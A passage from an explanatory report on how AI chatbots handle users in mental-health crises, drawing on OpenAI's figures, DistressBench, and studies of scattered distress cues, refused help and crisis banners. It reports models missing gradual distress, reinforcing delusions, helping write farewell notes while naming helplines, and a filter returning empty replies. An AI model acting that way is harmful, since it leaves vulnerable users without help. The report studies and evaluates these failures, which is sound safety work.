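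| 5 | 243 to 49 | 83% |

A classifier that reads each message alone never gives a score above 6%. With a threshold of 30%, it lets all five messages through, while a system that keeps count across messages reacts at the third. Looking for a short burst of high scores works for weapons instructions, but it would fail here unless each score was already based on the earlier messages too.

Real remarks aren't independent. Poor sleep alone can make someone miss a seminar and lose concentration, and the parent of a newborn might send several of these messages. If the five remarks carry only as much information as three independent ones, the probability falls from 83% to 36%. A 36% probability is enough for the assistant to ask how the student is doing, because a mistaken question does very little harm, but not enough to contact the student's family.

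### OpenAI's figures and its October 2025 update

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The first estimate covers only explicit signs, so it would leave out the student above.

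By then, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had already sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They alleged in August 2025 that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies the claims families have brought against it, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over teenagers' suicides, though a settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

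OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that the work cut responses that fall short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The company also published test scores for the versions of August 15 and October 3, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

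| Test | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October | Fall in unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The biggest gains are on the new tests of emotional reliance and psychosis, but part of those gains probably comes from how OpenAI chose the test cases. It built the tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would also have scored higher. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Even so, the choice of cases probably doesn't explain all of a rise as large as 27.3% to 92.6%.

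OpenAI also estimated that its latest models at the time were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Outside tests of later models had less favourable results, particularly when the signs of distress were scattered.

### The same signs, together or scattered

Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for everyday help, such as a reply to a friend or a meal made from pasta and an egg. With three community mental health support workers in London, they added five remarks that hinted at depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They wrote the remarks for each problem at three strengths, which made nine scenarios. One of the milder remarks about depression is "Sorry slow, not sleeping well". The user made all five remarks in the 21st message, or one each in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

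Two of the support workers decided how strong the assistant's last reply should be in each case. At minimum, the reply had to suggest that the user might want support. In the most serious cases, it had to address the user's safety before the task. When the two workers disagreed, the researchers used the lower standard.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks scattered | Suggested any support, remarks scattered |
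|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

In some of these failures, the model didn't detect the user's distress, or at least didn't show that it had. Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge the distress in 57% of its last replies when the remarks were scattered, compared with 1% when they came together. GPT-5.5 more often noticed the distress but did too little. It usually suggested some support, but the support workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios.

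The study could exaggerate the gap because it scored only the reply to the 21st message. A model that had suggested seeing a doctor at the 11th message got no credit for it, and a user who had heard the suggestion once might not want it again. But the 21st message always contained a new remark, and Grok ignored the distress more than half the time. The standard comes from two people at one London service, who expected almost the same response whether the remarks came together or separately.

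Both versions had 21 messages, so the gap between them comes from scattering rather than length. In another study that Peart and colleagues describe, Kalinich and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by inserting statements with suicidal thoughts into transcripts of real psychotherapy after anything from 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged these statements less reliably the later they appeared.

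Long conversations may also change the assistant's own behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that therapy-like exchanges move a model away from its usual character. The Seattle company Mpathic tested six leading models on suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up over time.

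### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens after a model recognises a crisis. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of them three messages long. For each conversation, the clinicians and counsellors revised a list of things a good reply should do, such as naming a particular crisis service. Three language models judged the replies of 25 models against these lists. The best model satisfied 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model satisfied 71.4%.

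The paper found that among conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the specified actions in 35.3%. For example, it might have named a general helpline when the clinician wanted a specific one. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which summarises an article in TIME, makes a broader and more alarming claim, that in about 35% of test dialogues the models recognised distress but offered no useful resources.

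Rein and colleagues examined 200 of those incomplete responses. In 94.5%, the model offered some route to human help, and in 77.0% it named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is representative, the model offered no route to human help in about 1.9% of recognised crises (35.3% × 5.5%).

The models had more trouble calming a situation than providing a phone number. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. It could be warm and harmless but do little about the danger. The researchers then showed each model its own reply beside one that met a criterion it had missed. For criteria that made up 85% of the weight lost in scoring, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what to look for, but didn't prefer it when asked which was better to send. So inability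 is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. But the models' preferences also depended partly on the length of the replies, and longer replies tended to score higher on the benchmark.

Models didn't give more help to users in greater need. Their average DistressBench scores were about the same for users planning self-harm and users already acting on a plan. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) tested four chatbots with simulated adolescents and found that their replies covered more of the clinical guidelines in moderate cases than in severe ones.

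A good first reply may not be enough, because people often turn down help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

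Models that kept recommending outside help through more of the user's refusals didn't necessarily provide better care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help during the refusals but asked about safety in nearly every reply. Only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to help someone in a suicidal crisis, focuses on that question. Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, but repeating a phone number ten times does little to address a user's statement that "I don't want to talk to anyone else".

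A model can also help and harm in the same reply. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested 77 model variants for 14 behaviours in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised summaries of patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats.

According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Digital Trends reports that older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats. But most models still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some advised the user to seek support but completed the task anyway, a reply that would pass a test that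 only checks for a helpline number.

### When the added layer fails

Most of these results come from tests of the model alone. Peart et al. and Nepal et al. used the API with no system prompt, so their tests didn't include the consumer apps' classifiers and notices. A notice with a helpline number could make up for a model's failure to give one, but it can't calm the user or retract a farewell note the model has already written.

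The crisis notice can also fail to appear when the model responds appropriately. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Its notice is a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and ran each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. The banner appeared for four of the descriptions, but not in any of the 160 runs of the other ten.

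In one pair of descriptions, the banner failed but the model didn't. In the first, a 27-year-old man reported suicidal thoughts and a method he had considered, and the banner appeared in all 16 runs. The second added normal medical test results, which didn't make him any safer, and the banner appeared in none. In all 32 runs, the model advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had judged acceptable. The extra text may have diluted the signal, as harmless text did for Google's averaging probe, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

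Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a researcher saying the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for inversion is weaker than the evidence that the banner is unreliable. The banner appeared for one of the six descriptions in which the patient had identified a method, and for three of the other eight. If the method had no effect on the banner, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. An unreliable banner is a problem even if it isn't inverted, because neither users nor doctors can predict when it will appear.

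One of the 25 models in DistressBench came with another faulty layer, a filter that returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. It left users without an answer in 34.2% of the conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, the more dangerous subject. A test that rewards refusals would count every empty reply as a success.

Few tests cover the complete product. Stanford's Brainstorm Lab and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI using teen test accounts, with parental controls turned on where possible. They also tested Claude, which has no teen accounts because Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18. The assistants did fairly well in short exchanges about explicit suicidal thoughts, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according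 to the assessment (described in Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*). So the added layers didn't make up for the models' weaknesses in those tests, though companies have released newer models since.

### Notices, age prediction and alerts

Companies now combine several measures. Anthropic told Axios that its classifiers recognise signs of crisis and show sources of support during the conversation. ChatGPT has a safety router, while activation capping is still a research method. Other measures depend on who the user is or bring in another person.

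An age-prediction system estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use their account, and applies stricter settings to probable minors. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was building such a system for ChatGPT. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the classifier identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would miss 10 minors and restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. Those adults could accept the restrictions or prove their age, which usually means giving the company a document or a photograph.

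An alert can reach someone who can visit or phone. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported OpenAI's plans to strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add trusted contacts. A contact the user chose in advance is safer than one the system picks automatically. For a teenager abused at home, an alert to a parent could increase the danger. Developers can't assume the system would detect the abuse, because domestic abuse was one of the subjects on which most models responded more weakly to scattered remarks.

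A human reviewer can check a flag before the company contacts anyone, but reviewers can't read every flagged conversation on a service as large as ChatGPT. If a classifier caught 90% of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs each week and wrongly flagged 0.1% of all other users, it would flag about 1.9 million people a week. If each reviewer read 500 conversations a week, the company would need about 3,800 reviewers. It is more practical to show a notice to everyone the classifier flags and send only the most serious cases to a reviewer.

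New York and California laws require some of these measures for companion chatbots, which offer users an ongoing relationship. Since November 2025, New York has required developers to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts.

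These rules set a minimum that the tested models already meet in simple cases. Nearly every first reply in the study by Nepal and colleagues recommended outside help. Current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do after a refusal. Peart and colleagues criticise the New York and California laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so distress that emerges gradually can fall outside them. A law covering the student's five messages would be hard to write, because no single message creates a clear duty to act. A legal minimum is still useful when a company would otherwise provide no crisis response.

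### Missed crises and people who stop confiding

A person can die if a crisis is missed, which justifies a very low threshold for asking a gentle question or showing a small notice. But someone who sees a helpline banner every time they mention a sad film may learn to ignore it.

Human review and alerts, like bans, need a higher threshold than milder measures. Human review means a stranger reads what may be the most private thing the user has ever written. An alert, even a correct one, can reveal an illness or a relationship that the user had kept secret from their family, and the user may not have been in immediate danger.

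People may also stop confiding in an assistant. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which a virtual interviewer screened people for mental health problems. Participants who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed their sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was involved. Users who know an assistant may notify someone could become as guarded as they are with people. The classifier would then have less evidence, and its recall could fall even though nobody had changed it. A poor response can also discourage people from confiding. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, women described withdrawing from further help after their doctors had been dismissive or judgmental.

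Many people find it useful to talk to a chatbot about their mental health, so ending the conversation can take away support. In a survey for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% of 2,000 adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These self-reports don't prove that chatbots caused the benefit or the harm, but they make it hard to defend a policy of ending every sensitive conversation.

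Asking a question early avoids most of these problems. After the student's third message, the assistant could ask whether things had been difficult lately. The answer would be better evidence than another remark about sleep, and the student would still decide how much to say.

### What simulated users can't show

Scripted users can't answer when a model asks how they are. In the experiment by Peart and colleagues, the user's messages were fixed in advance, so if a model asked this, the next message was about pasta or some other task. The model therefore got no credit for the information a good question would have gained. The users in the study by Nepal and colleagues had no age or history and refused help in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain, hesitate or change their mind.

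Simulated users that respond to the assistant avoid this problem but behave as their designers expect. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 14,256 simulations to test how assistants deal with a crisis that the user mentioned earlier. Its designers assigned fixed probabilities to the paths a user could take afterwards. For example, the user had a 50% chance of taking the path towards recovery, which meant asking for a next step and committing to it. The paper cautions that the probabilities aren't estimates of what happens to real people in crisis. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) had language models write whole counselling conversations and found that these conversations lacked the dynamics of human ones.

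Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each turn of the DistressBench conversations to find where a model's responses began to get worse. The clinicians' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, and the researchers dropped that analysis. The same clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 when they judged the final replies using specific criteria. A developer who wants to train a classifier to react at the right moment will have the same difficulty getting reliable labels.

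The largest gap in the evidence is about outcomes. Simulations can measure how often an assistant names a crisis line, but not how often people call it or whether the call helps. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US service people can text, told TIME that people have contacted it after learning of it from chatbots. She said it remains unclear how effective such recommendations are and how an assistant should hand a person over to a human.
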